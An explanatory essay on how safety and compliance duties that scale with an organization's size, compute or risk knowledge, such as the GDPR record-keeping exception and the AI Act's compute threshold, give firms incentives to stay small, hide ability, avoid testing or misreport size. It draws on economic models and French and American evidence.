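# Perverse incentives when safety obligations scale with an organization's own capability

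## What does it mean for safety duties to grow with an organization's capability?

Safety duties are seldom the same for every organization. A chemical works with thousands of employees usually has more legal duties than a workshop with ten, and a large bank faces closer supervision than a small one. This reflects a principle lawyers call proportionality, which holds that duties should be lighter where the risk is smaller or the organization has fewer resources. Lawmakers apply it by tying duties to some feature of the organization, such as its headcount, its output, the hazards of its products or its skill at controlling them. Organizations have some control over all of these, so a firm may have a reason not to grow, become more expert or test its products more closely if doing so would bring heavier duties.

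Two European laws set the threshold for their duties in different ways. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, obliges organizations to keep records of how they process personal data. According to WP29's *WP 29 Position Paper Article 30 5 GDPR*, a statement by what was then the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, organizations with fewer than 250 employees need keep no such records unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as criminal convictions. A joinery with 40 staff that takes visitors' names once, for an open day, does not need to record that processing. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains an agreed text that would raise the limit to 1,000 employees and loosen the conditions. An organization below the new limit would have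 to keep records only of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, or that is a core activity for which the GDPR requires a data protection officer. According to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026), members adopted the package in late November 2026, but it takes effect only after the Council formally adopts it too, so the 250-employee limit still applied at that point.

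The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses a different kind of threshold, based on training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Article 51 sets the threshold at 10^25 operations for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The same threshold applies to a company with 30 employees and one with 30,000.

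Each law relies on a threshold, a measured value above which more duties apply. The GDPR exception is also a carve-out, meaning an exemption or simplified duty for a named class of organizations, usually small ones. Some laws have several thresholds that sort organizations into tiers of duty. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), the legal scholar C. Steven Bradford imagines a disability access rule that requires elevators, flashing alarm lights and Braille signs in large new buildings, only the lights and signs in medium-sized ones, and only the signs in very small ones.

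### Four quantities that can set a duty

Size is the most familiar basis for scaling duties. Bradford lists American examples, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covered only employers with 15 or more employees, and a securities law that required companies to register if they had more than $10 million in assets and at least 500 shareholders. In a 1981 survey he cites, regulators mostly measured size by number of employees, revenue, assets and market share, though some used bank deposits or energy consumption.

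The scale of an activity is separate from the size of the organization. A firm of fifty people can run a service with millions of users or rent enough computing power to train a very large model, and a headcount test would miss both.

A duty can also depend on the measured danger of a product. Under Article 51, a model can fall into the systemic-risk class through the compute figure or through an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, that finds high impact capabilities. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure. Even the evaluation measures only what a model can do, which is a rough guide to harm.

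Safety maturity, meaning how well an organization can find, measure and control the risks it creates, is the hardest kind of capability to quantify. Laws tend to tie duties to it indirectly, through what the organization knows. The GDPR's record-keeping exception no longer applies when processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, and ordinarily only the firm is in a position to judge this. A firm with a competent privacy officer will notice more risks, and so find that it must keep more records, than a firm where nobody knows what to look for.

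| What the duty scales with | Example | Who measures it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the organization | GDPR record-keeping exception below 250 employees | The firm counts its own staff | Nobody as a matter of routine; the firm treats itself as exempt |
| Scale of the activity | AI Act presumption above 10^25 training operations | The developer | The developer, to the European Commission |
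| Measured danger of the product | AI Act classification by evaluated "high impact capabilities" | The developer; the Commission can also make its own assessment | The developer; the Commission can act without a report |
| Safety maturity or knowledge | GDPR exception lapses where processing is likely to put rights at risk | The firm, by its own judgment | Nobody as a matter of routine |

In every row the organization makes the first measurement, but the AI Act at least sets a deadline. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. Developers can give early notice because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the compute up front, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* (a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text). If the Commission learns of an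 unreported model, it can put the model in the systemic-risk class itself.

### Why lawmakers go easier on small organizations

The main reason is that much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. Reading the regulation, working out whether it applies, designing the form and training the staff take about as long for five employees as for five hundred. Bradford reports that a jewelry company with 90 employees told Congress it had spent $4,000 revising job descriptions and application forms for a single disability law, plus $2,500 a year to keep up with regulation in general. A larger firm can also hire a specialist, while the owner of a small one fills in the forms. One estimate he cites put the cost of all federal regulation in 2000 at $6,975 per employee in firms with fewer than twenty staff, about 60% more than in larger firms.

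These figures are uncertain because many come from surveys, and firms that dislike regulation have reason to exaggerate its cost. Exemptions also complicate the comparison, since a small firm's costs may be low only because the full rule never applied to it. Bradford notes that a 1986 study by William Brock and David Evans found no substantial advantage of scale in pollution control, which Brock and Evans suspected was due to existing exemptions. Still, most of the studies Bradford reviews do find an advantage of scale, despite using different kinds of data.

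Lawmakers also assume that a bigger organization can do more harm. Without controls, a factory that doubles its output will emit roughly twice the pollution, and a securities offering of $100 million puts more savings at risk than one of $1 million. This assumption is less reliable than the point about fixed costs. The law professor Richard Pierce, whom Bradford disputes, argues that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation exists to prevent. The evidence on workplace deaths does not fully support either view. A 2007 Los Angeles Times article, *Tailored regulation may not spell relief*, described research at RAND, a policy institute, which found fewer deaths at sites belonging to small businesses than at sites of the same size belonging to medium-size companies. Federal safety regulators had put the two in the same tier because they considered the size of the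 site but not the size of the firm.

Exempting smaller firms also reduces the regulator's workload. Small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99% of companies in the EU, according to the Council of the European Union, so an inspectorate that exempts them can focus on the remaining 1%. But some of the work remains, because someone must still check that firms claiming an exemption qualify for it.

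Finally, heavy uniform duties can protect the firms that already dominate a market. One study in Bradford's review found that small mines' share of coal output fell from 1.16% to 1.01% after the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. Large firms may welcome a costly rule if it drives out smaller rivals and lets prices rise, but Bradford found mixed evidence for this. Large drug companies seem to have gained in this way from federal regulation in the 1960s, while a study of cotton-dust standards found no such gain. More recently, a paper by Chambers and McLaughlin for the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, found that growth in an industry's regulation is associated with fewer small firms and no significant change in the number of large ones. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the fixed-cost explanation.

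### Bradford's economic case for exemptions

Bradford turns the point about fixed costs into a short proof. He starts by granting what he calls a "heroic" assumption, that the rule does more good than harm when it applies to every firm. He then asks whether exempting some firms would do even better.

The cost of applying the rule to one firm has a fixed part, FC, and a part that grows with the firm's size S at a rate α, so the total is FC + αS. The benefit has no fixed part. A minimum-wage law does nothing at a company with no workers, and a scrubber on the chimney of a closed factory cleans no air. So the benefit is βS, where β is the benefit per unit of size. Society loses by regulating the firm whenever

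FC + αS > βS, which means S < FC / (β − α).

Any firm below that size should be exempt. (β must be larger than α, or the rule would not be worth having at any size.) Suppose the rule has a fixed cost of $10,000, a further cost of $50 per employee and a benefit of $150 per employee. The break-even size is then 100 employees. Applying the rule to a firm of 20 costs $11,000 and yields $3,000 of benefit, while applying it to a firm of 500 costs $35,000 and yields $75,000.

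The conclusion holds even if the benefit curve is not a straight line. If Pierce is right that small firms do more harm for their size, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. If critics of big business such as Ralph Nader are right, it starts shallow and steepens. In both cases the benefit starts at zero and the cost starts at FC, so the cost must exceed the benefit for the very smallest firms. The conclusion also holds for tiered rules. A lighter tier makes it worthwhile to regulate some smaller firms, but it has its own fixed costs and therefore its own break-even size. Only a rule with no fixed costs would be an exception, and Bradford doubts that many exist.

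Bradford then adds two complications, both of which narrow the exemption. The first is that firms could respond to a rule by merging or closing. Suppose five small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that yields a benefit of 90 per firm. Considered separately, each firm should be exempt. But if the five can merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm can comply for 350, the total cost is 400 against a benefit of 450. The rule should then apply, and an exemption would only preserve five firms that are too small to be efficient. He argues that sparing small firms from competition is no reason to exempt them.

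The other is that exemptions cost money to run. Regulators must write and police them, firms must find out whether they qualify, and some will reorganize so that they do. An exemption makes sense only where the loss from regulating a firm is larger than these costs. With the numbers above, if the exemption costs $4,000 for each firm it covers, the break-even size falls from 100 employees to 60. If it costs more than $10,000 per firm, nobody should be exempt. So despite the general proof, whether an exemption is worthwhile must be decided case by case, and it depends partly on how much avoidance the exemption causes, which Bradford does not estimate.

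### Where the organization controls the measurement

Scaled duties are a worry because an organization can influence S, the quantity that sets its duties, by changing what it does, what it reports or what it finds out. The formula leaves this out by treating S as given.

These responses affect safety differently. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold may make the public safer, even if its motive was to save on compliance. A company that moves staff into a separate legal entity, or counts its computing in a favorable way, is as dangerous as before, and the regulator sees less of it. An organization that skips a test because a bad result would trigger new duties is also as dangerous as before, but neither it nor the regulator learns what the test would have shown. Duties that depend on measured danger or on what the organization knows are most vulnerable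 to this last response.

Harm can also shift to exempt firms without any firm shrinking or hiding anything. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm partly because the exemption channels harmful activity towards them. Customers and contracts move to firms that can do the work without the cost of complying with the rule.

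EU lawmakers accept that the problem exists, at least for growth. A summary of the Commission's proposal, published on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, describes the sharp increase in obligations above 250 employees as a "cliff-edge" that can discourage growth. The remedy for record-keeping is mostly to raise the threshold to 1,000 employees. However, being below a threshold proves little about a company's motives. A business with 240 employees may not need 260, and many firms do grow past the limits. According to the Council of the European Union, about 20% of the EU's "small mid-caps", the companies just above the small-business limits, had been below them three years earlier.

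Some rules do the opposite and lighten the duties of organizations that demonstrate sophistication. Bank regulators, for instance, have let some banks with approved risk models calculate their own capital requirements. The AI Act does this on a small scale. Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets the condition for high impact capabilities can still argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must then give "objective, detailed and new reasons". Such rules encourage organizations to measure their risks well, but also to appear to do so, and large organizations can more easily afford to build a convincing case.

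## When does a lighter duty make it pay to stay small, unskilled or unobserved?

Bradford's formula takes each firm's size as given, but economists have also modelled firms that respond to a rule by choosing their size, how much of their ability to show, or whether to investigate their own risks. In each case, simple algebra gives a rough idea of how large the response should be.

### Stopping at a threshold

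Suppose a firm of size q earns aq − q²/2 a year, where a is the firm's type, meaning how good its business is. Profit rises with size until q reaches a and then falls, so with no rules a firm of type 100 grows to size 100 and earns 5,000.

Now a law imposes a duty on every firm larger than T, and complying costs F a year whatever the firm's size. Economists call a threshold like this, where the cost jumps all at once, a notch. A firm that would naturally grow past T can grow to a, earn a²/2 and pay F. Or it can stop at T, earn aT − T²/2 and pay nothing. The profit it gives up by stopping is

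a²/2 − (aT − T²/2) = (a − T)²/2.

It therefore stops at the threshold if (a − T)²/2 < F, which means a < T + √(2F).

If the threshold is 90 and compliance costs 50, firms of types 90 to 100 all stop at 90. A type-95 firm gives up 12.5 of profit to save 50. A type-100 firm breaks even, because stopping at 90 would lose it exactly 50. A type-105 firm would lose 112.5, so it grows and pays the compliance cost. A chart of firm sizes would show a cluster at 90, which economists call bunching, and a gap between 90 and 100.

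If the compliance cost quadruples to 200, firms up to type 110 stop at 90. The affected range only doubles, because the loss from stopping short grows with the square of the distance. A firm loses almost nothing by trimming the last few units of size, so even a low compliance cost will hold back some firms. But a type-500 firm would have to give up 84,050 to save 200, so no plausible duty would hold it back.

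Many duties also have a running cost on every unit of the firm's size. If firms above 90 units pay 50 plus 2 for every unit, a firm that grows from 90 to 91 owes the 2 on its first 90 units as well. Types up to 113 now stop at 90.

Since each of these firms gives up fairly little, the loss to the economy can be small even when many firms bunch below a threshold. Gourio and Roys (2014) estimated that removing the threshold in French labor rules that begin at 50 employees would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same. If new firms could enter easily, the gain would be about a tenth of that. These estimates cover lost output but not effects on safety.

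A firm can also grow and report that it has not. If inspectors catch such a firm 16% of the time and fine it 200, the expected penalty is 32, which is less than the 50 it would cost to comply. Firms up to type 98 still prefer to stop at 90, because that costs them less than 32, but every larger firm hides its size and nobody complies. In general, concealment costs less than compliance whenever the expected penalty is below F. In practice, concealment should be most common just above the threshold, because inspectors would find it much easier to catch a firm of 500 claiming to be a firm of 90 than a firm of 105 doing so. In official statistics, firms that conceal their size appear at 90 alongside the firms that really stopped there.

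### Why shrinking to escape a rule can reduce harm

When a firm limits its growth to avoid a duty, whether the public loses depends on what the duty would have achieved. In Kaplow's model, firms differ in productivity, which the regulator cannot see, and every unit they produce harms outsiders. Complying with the rule reduces the harm per unit but does not eliminate it. The most productive firms grow past the exemption level and comply, a middle group produces exactly at that level to stay exempt, and the least productive firms would have stayed below it anyway.

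In the example above, with a threshold of 90 and a compliance cost of 50, the type-100 firm does equally well by stopping at 90 or growing to 100. If each unit from an exempt firm does harm of 10 and the rule halves this, the firm does harm of 900 if it stops and 500 if it grows and complies, so stopping does the public 400 more harm. But if the rule lowers the harm per unit only to 9.5, the growing firm does harm of 950, and the public is better off if it stops at 90. For this firm, the two choices do equal harm when the rule cuts harm per unit by 10%, because stopping makes the firm 10% smaller.

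This is why Kaplow concludes that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. Under the feeble rule, a type-102 firm grows because stopping at 90 would lose it 72 and save it 50, a net loss of 22. Stopping would also reduce harm by 69, from 969 to 900, but the firm does not count harm to others when it decides. Under the effective rule, a type-98 firm gains 18 by stopping at 90, while the harm it does rises from 490 to 900.

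Kaplow goes further, arguing that a rule with an exemption can be worth having even if compliance is so expensive that no firm complies and every large firm cuts back to the exempt size. The rule then caps output. Firms just above the cap lose almost nothing by cutting back to it, and each unit they cut reduces the harm they do.

Kaplow's results also complicate Bradford's formula, in which a higher fixed cost always justifies a higher exemption. When a regulator raises the exemption level, some firms shrink to that level, saving compliance costs but giving up profit. For the firm on the borderline, these two amounts are equal, so the only net effect of its shrinking is the change in harm. Compliance costs still affect which firm is on the borderline, but Kaplow shows that this can push the best exemption level either up or down. If unregulated output does enough harm, the best exemption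 can be zero, however expensive compliance is. One reason is that an exemption keeps small firms in business that would otherwise have closed, and they all operate without safeguards.

If the government could set separate taxes on exempt and regulated output, each equal to the harm that output causes, firms would choose the right size and the government could let them decide whether to comply. A tax on exempt output alone should usually be lower than the harm, because a higher tax would push too many firms into the regulated range, where they still do some harm but pay no tax on it.

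Kaplow assumes that harm rises in proportion to output and that the regulator measures output accurately. The assumption about harm suits chimney smoke better than rare, large accidents. The assumption about measurement matters more here, because a firm that conceals its size does not produce any less, so the public gets none of the benefit it would get if the firm actually shrank.

### Hiding ability

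A regulator can often check a firm's size, but it mostly has to infer ability from results. If the regulator deals with the same firm repeatedly, and good results now bring stricter demands later, the firm has a reason to perform below its ability, which economists call the ratchet effect.

The idea comes from the study of planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modelled an enterprise that weighs today's reward against tomorrow's harder target. In a simple version, a factory earns a bonus of 10 for each unit above its target, and each year the planner moves the target halfway to whatever the factory last produced. One extra unit this year earns 10, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by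 a quarter, and so on, so the factory loses 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 in bonuses, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, those losses are worth 8.33 today, so the extra unit is really worth 1.67 to the factory.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) thought it more realistic that planners don't commit to a rule and revise the terms as they learn. In their model a factory has either high or low productivity, and only the factory knows which. The planner offers terms that just keep an unproductive factory going, and a productive factory makes a profit on the same terms. This profit rises with the planner's belief that the factory is unproductive, so a productive factory gains by looking worse than it is. The planner can sometimes get it to reveal its productivity, but may have to accept worse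 terms in the first period. They expected some form of this ratchet effect in any long relationship of this kind, including taxation and delegation inside a company.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the firm's costs but cannot tell whether low costs come from natural efficiency or hard work. Once a firm reveals exactly how efficient it is, the regulator sets second-period terms that leave it no profit.

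An able firm imitates a less able one because a small pretence costs it very little, for the same reason that trimming a few units costs little at a notch. In the notation of the threshold example, a type-100 firm that behaves like a type-99 firm loses 0.5 today. If each step down in apparent ability saves it 2 in later demands, the firm gains by pretending. It gains most by behaving like type 98, which loses it 2 and saves it 4, because each further step costs more than it saves.

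Laffont and Tirole proved that no set of first-period payments will make all types of firm reveal their true ability, even when the regulator draws every inference it can from their behavior. The regulator therefore cannot learn every firm's ability by adding 2 to whatever the firm showed. Paying the efficient firm in advance for the profit it will lose by being honest also fails, because a payment that large attracts a slightly less efficient firm, which can match the good result for one period, collect the money and quit before the harder terms arrive. So firms of different ability end up giving the same performance, and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

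If the regulator could bind itself at the start, its best plan in this model would be to offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first, so the firm would have no reason to pretend. But Laffont and Tirole point out that one administration cannot bind the next, and that contracts can rarely cover new technologies in advance. Workers have the same doubts about employers, and Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

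Safety rules add a further difficulty, because a regulator can learn two things from a firm's results. One is how cheaply the firm can control its risks. Suppose the law requires a factory to cut its emissions by 50%, and a skilled engineering team could cut them by 80% at little extra cost. If the regulator will then make 80% the factory's new legal minimum, the factory may prefer not to hire the team. A promise not to tighten the rule would help here, though the regulator would give up some reductions. The other thing a regulator may learn is that the firm's activity is more dangerous than anyone thought. A regulator that promised to ignore this would have to leave a known hazard alone, so it probably should not make that promise even if it could.

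### Avoiding knowledge

Besides hiding its ability, a firm can avoid a duty by choosing not to learn about a danger. Suppose a manufacturer can test a product for 1, the test has a 20% chance of showing danger, and a finding of danger triggers a duty costing 50. Testing then costs 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 on average, and not testing costs nothing. The firm will not test unless it has some other use for the result.

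Now suppose that the duty applies by default until a clean test shows it to be unnecessary. Testing still costs 11, but a firm that does not test now pays the full 50.

| Rule | Cost if the firm does not test | Average cost if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of danger triggers the duty | 0 | 11 |
| The duty applies until a clean test lifts it | 50 | 11 |

The test, the danger and the duty are the same in both rows. But the default rule can waste money. If the test cost 60 instead of 1, no firm would take it, and the 80% of firms with safe products would each pay 50 unnecessarily.

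By the same arithmetic, a rule can reward a lack of skill. Suppose that an amateur test also costs 1 but finds only a quarter of the dangers that the expert test finds. The chance of a bad result falls from 20% to 5%, and the average cost of testing falls from 11 to 3.5. The firm prefers the amateur test under both rules. A default duty therefore gets firms to test, but not to use the expert test.

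The zero in the table is correct only if nothing happens to an ignorant firm whose product turns out to be dangerous. Under strict liability, however, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. If a dangerous product would lead to damages of 100 on average, and the duty would prevent the harm, then ignorance costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 and testing costs 11, so the firm tests even though a bad result triggers the duty.

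Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize what economists had already established. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that strict liability leads to the socially best amount of information and care, as did a paper he wrote with Kaplow the same year. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if its care fell below a legal standard, Shavell found that the outcome depends on whether the court counts a failure to test as a fault. If the court judges a firm only by what it knew, an ignorant firm that took ordinary precautions pays nothing, and the choice is again between 0 and 11. If the court also counts the failure to test, the firm can be liable for staying ignorant. Kaplow and Shavell worried instead that negligence rules make people investigate too much,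 because anyone who meets the standard of care avoids paying for the harm that still occurs.

The prospect of paying damages often encourages firms to learn about their risks, but only if they could really have to pay. If the firm in the example has assets of only 30, it cannot lose more than that, so ignorance costs it an expected 0.2 × 30 = 6 and it does not test. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits work less well against small firms for this reason, and that small firms also have less reputation to lose. Size exemptions usually cover these same firms.

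Insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to learn whether its activity is dangerous. A firm that does not know can buy full cover at the average price. If it finds out, it may face the much higher cost of a dangerous activity. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a firm that dislikes risk may therefore prefer not to know, even when the information is free and would help it choose the right precautions. Insurers limit this effect by raising premiums for customers with bad records. The analysis also applies to regulatory standards enforced with fines, but not to penalties that no insurer can cover, such as the loss of a license.

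Another kind of duty requires firms to publish what they find. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared this with letting firms decide, on the assumption that firms are not liable for harm. Suppose that a maker earns 14 on a product that buyers believe is harmless, 6 on one they believe is dangerous, and 10 if they think the two are equally likely. If the maker must disclose its results, a test brings 14 or 6, which averages 10, so it gains nothing by testing. (In the full model it gains a little, because it can adjust its price to the news.)

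If disclosure is voluntary, a maker with a bad result keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell it from a maker that never tested. Buyers do become more suspicious of silence, so if 40% of makers have tested, a silent maker earns 9 instead of 10. But a test now brings 14 or 9, an average of 11.5, so it is worth up to 2.5 to the maker. Buyers can then identify 20% of the products as harmless, while the makers of another 20% know that theirs are dangerous and do not say so. With compulsory disclosure, nobody in this example tests, so nobody learns which products are dangerous.

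Polinsky and Shavell proved that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which. Under strict liability, the choice makes no difference in their basic model, because buyers are compensated for any harm and don't need to know the risk. The model also assumes that the harm falls on buyers. If it falls on bystanders instead, buyers have less reason to pay extra for a safe product, so even voluntary disclosure will give firms little reason to test.

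Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should make them disclose everything. But the tests American regulators require are narrow. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and need not check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A regulator can order the right test only if it already knows roughly where the danger lies.

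### When the effect should be large or negligible

The effect of a size threshold depends on how much a firm loses by stopping short. If profit in the first example fell four times as fast on either side of a firm's natural size, a duty costing 50 would hold back only types 90 to 95. A company in a market where a slightly larger product wins most of the customers loses a lot by stopping short, so a threshold should hardly affect it. One-off costs hold firms back less than annual ones. A growing firm that must eventually spend 50 once saves only about 5 in interest by waiting a year, so no firm above type 93 would wait. The effect also depends on how many firms are near the threshold. In the first example, a duty costing 50 changes no firm's size if none has a natural size between 90 and 100.

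The ratchet effect needs a regulator that deals with the same firm repeatedly and bases its demands on that firm's own record. If the regulator sets one standard from a whole industry's results, a single firm's performance barely moves it, although the firms could still hold back together. Competition can also remove the effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labor market and almost absent with it. Laffont and Tirole point to a similar contrast in theory. In a model by Bengt Holmström, workers in a competitive market try to prove that they are efficient because future employers will pay for it. A regulated firm usually cannot take its good record to a rival regulator, but it may have customers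 who reward the ability that the regulator would penalize, in which case holding back reduces its sales.

Testing benefits a firm only if the result is worth more to it than the duty it may trigger. In the example the result would have to be worth more than 11, perhaps because it helps the firm fix a defect before customers find it. If there is a 2% chance of a bad result, testing costs 2 on average, and many firms would pay that to reassure a large buyer. If the chance is 60%, testing costs 31, so the firms with the most reason to suspect danger have the strongest incentive not to test. Full liability reverses this incentive. With damages of 100, a firm with a 60% chance of danger expects to lose 60 if it doesn't test and 31 if it does, while a firm with a 2% chance expects to lose the same amount either way.

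## Do firms really stay below regulatory thresholds?

Economists who look for bunching just below limits on staff numbers, share value, sales and emissions often find it. But a firm can appear just below a limit without having stopped growing, for example by misreporting its size. It can also avoid a duty in ways that cause no bunching.

### How economists measure bunching

Small firms usually outnumber large ones, so a high count just below a threshold is little evidence by itself that firms are staying there to avoid a rule. Researchers must estimate how many firms would be there without the rule. Dharmapala (2016) did this for the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*. Section 404(b) makes companies hire an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. In practice it has applied only to companies with a public float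 of at least $75 million. Float is the market value of the shares not owned by insiders, such as directors and large shareholders.

Dharmapala collected nearly 161,000 float figures from annual filings for 1993 to 2015 and counted how many fell in each $1 million band between $50 million and $150 million. Dharmapala then fit a smooth curve to these counts, excluding the bands from $66 million to $83 million, where the rule might have changed companies' behavior. The curve predicts how many filings the excluded bands should hold. Before 2003, the actual counts around $75 million matched the prediction. From 2003 to 2015, the bands from $66 million to $75 million held 257 more filings than the 1,334 predicted, an excess of 19%.

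The size of the excess also suggests how much companies cut their float. The prediction is about 148 filings per $1 million of float, so 257 extra filings is the number expected across a $1.7 million range. Dharmapala therefore estimates an average cut of $1.7 million among companies near the threshold, including those that did not react.

The method works only if firm sizes would have followed a smooth curve without the rule, and if firms far from the threshold ignore the rule. Neither is certain. For instance, firms might prefer to report round numbers, which could create a cluster at 50 employees even in a country with no rule at that size. Researchers can guard against this by comparing years with and without the rule.

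Dharmapala found 257 extra filings among the 1,591 in those bands, but the count doesn't show which filings they were or how those companies kept their float down. A cluster also doesn't prove that the rule is bad for the company, because its managers may have their own reasons to avoid an auditor. To test this, Dharmapala left out companies whose insiders had unusually strong control, and the cluster remained. The cluster also measures only the net burden, since a company that gains investors' trust from the audit has less reason to stay below the threshold.

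### French firms that report 49 employees

France has the best-known cluster of firms just below a regulatory threshold. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. In tax returns, far more firms report 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied returns covering almost every French firm from 1995 to 2007, and took their main estimates from manufacturers in 2000. In most countries, the number of firms falls by a roughly constant proportion each time firm size doubles. In the French returns, this decline breaks at 50 employees and then resumes at a lower level. They attributed the cluster of firms at 49 employees to firms stopping short of the threshold, and the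 lower level beyond it to larger firms hiring fewer people because each employee costs more above the threshold.

They estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor and hold back firms that would otherwise have grown to as many as 58 employees. The tax estimate ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly they assume a firm's returns diminish as it grows. They put the total cost at 3.4% of GDP if French wages can only partly adjust, mainly because unemployment rises, and at 1.3% if wages adjust fully. Almost all of the 1.3% is the cost of compliance, which they count as pure waste, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size.

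Gourio and Roys reached a very different figure for the same threshold. In an earlier version of their paper, *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2012), they modelled the duties as a one-off cost of about one year's average salary plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%. A one-off cost can explain why firms hesitate at 49 employees even if the duties put little burden on firms that have already crossed. Garicano and colleagues object that firms still clustered at 49 even when they had had 50 or more employees within the previous five years, and so should already have paid any one-off cost.

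Both estimates rely on the number of employees that firms reported on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated that number from social security records, which list when each employee started and left. They used the tax form's definition, the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter. The cluster of firms at 49 employees disappears in the recalculated figures.

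They then compared each firm's reported headcount with its records for 2002 to 2015. About half of firms well below the threshold reported fewer employees than their records showed, probably through carelessness or confusion about whom to count. The share rose to about 70% among firms with around 50 employees. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on, each time bringing the reported number to 49. This pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

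Random errors in the social security data do not seem to have obscured a real cluster. Such errors should also have made many firms that declared 49 employees appear to have 48, and so to have over-reported by one. Askenazy and colleagues looked for a spike in over-reporting by one and did not find it.

Firms also faced no real penalty for misreporting their headcount, because the tax office generally did not use it to calculate tax and labor inspectors were looking for undeclared workers. The legal threshold for a works council used a different measure, full-time equivalents, which counts a half-time employee as half a person. Only the employer had all the information needed to calculate it, while unions and employees could see only the published figure from the tax return. As a result, the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed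 49, but barely changed when the real full-time equivalent did.

One dispute over profit-sharing in 2005 reached France's highest civil court only in 2017. The works council's auditor had counted 50.31 employees for November 2004 and the employer's auditor 49.98. The court accepted the higher figure.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They pointed out that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found that firms just below the threshold worked their staff longer, about 1,710 hours a year instead of 1,650, and invested more per worker. But if these averages are calculated from declared headcount, a firm with 51 employees that declares 49 will appear to have longer hours and more investment per worker even if nothing has changed. Their stronger reply is that they obtained similar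 costs using official headcounts from social security data, because their estimate depends mainly on the lower number of large firms, not on the cluster just below the threshold.

Misreporting probably explains most of the cluster of firms at 49 employees, while the effect on much larger firms remains disputed. Firms that declared 49 employees added as many real staff the next year as firms that declared more than 50. Firms that under-reported also grew no more slowly afterwards than similar firms that did not. However, the under-reporting firms had been growing faster beforehand, so this comparison does not rule out an effect of the threshold. Actual headcounts varied slightly less from year to year just below the threshold, which is a small sign that some firms did limit their size.

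The duties do cost firms money. Those declaring just under 50 employees made about €6,400 of profit per employee, against €5,300 for those just above, a difference of about €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues trace about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, and much of that money goes to the workers. In practice, the health and safety committee tends to come with the works council, so a firm of 55 that declares 49 probably has neither, though under-reporting does not make its workplace any safer. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief on the same research, suggest that the authorities could use social security data to check firms' sizes.

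### American companies that replace shares with debt

A company's float is harder to misreport than its headcount, because the share price is public. But a company can change its float without changing its business. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied American companies' filings from 1994 to 2018 around three thresholds. Until 2008, companies with a float below $25 million could publish less detailed accounts. Companies below $75 million avoid the audit of internal controls, and newly listed companies below $700 million have had several exemptions since 2012. Companies clustered below each threshold in the years it applied, but not in other years or at comparison points where no rule began.

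Research has found that companies stayed below the threshold mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares, with no change in their operations. A company that needs $5 million for a new warehouse can build it with a loan and keep its float lower, but it then carries more debt than it would otherwise choose.

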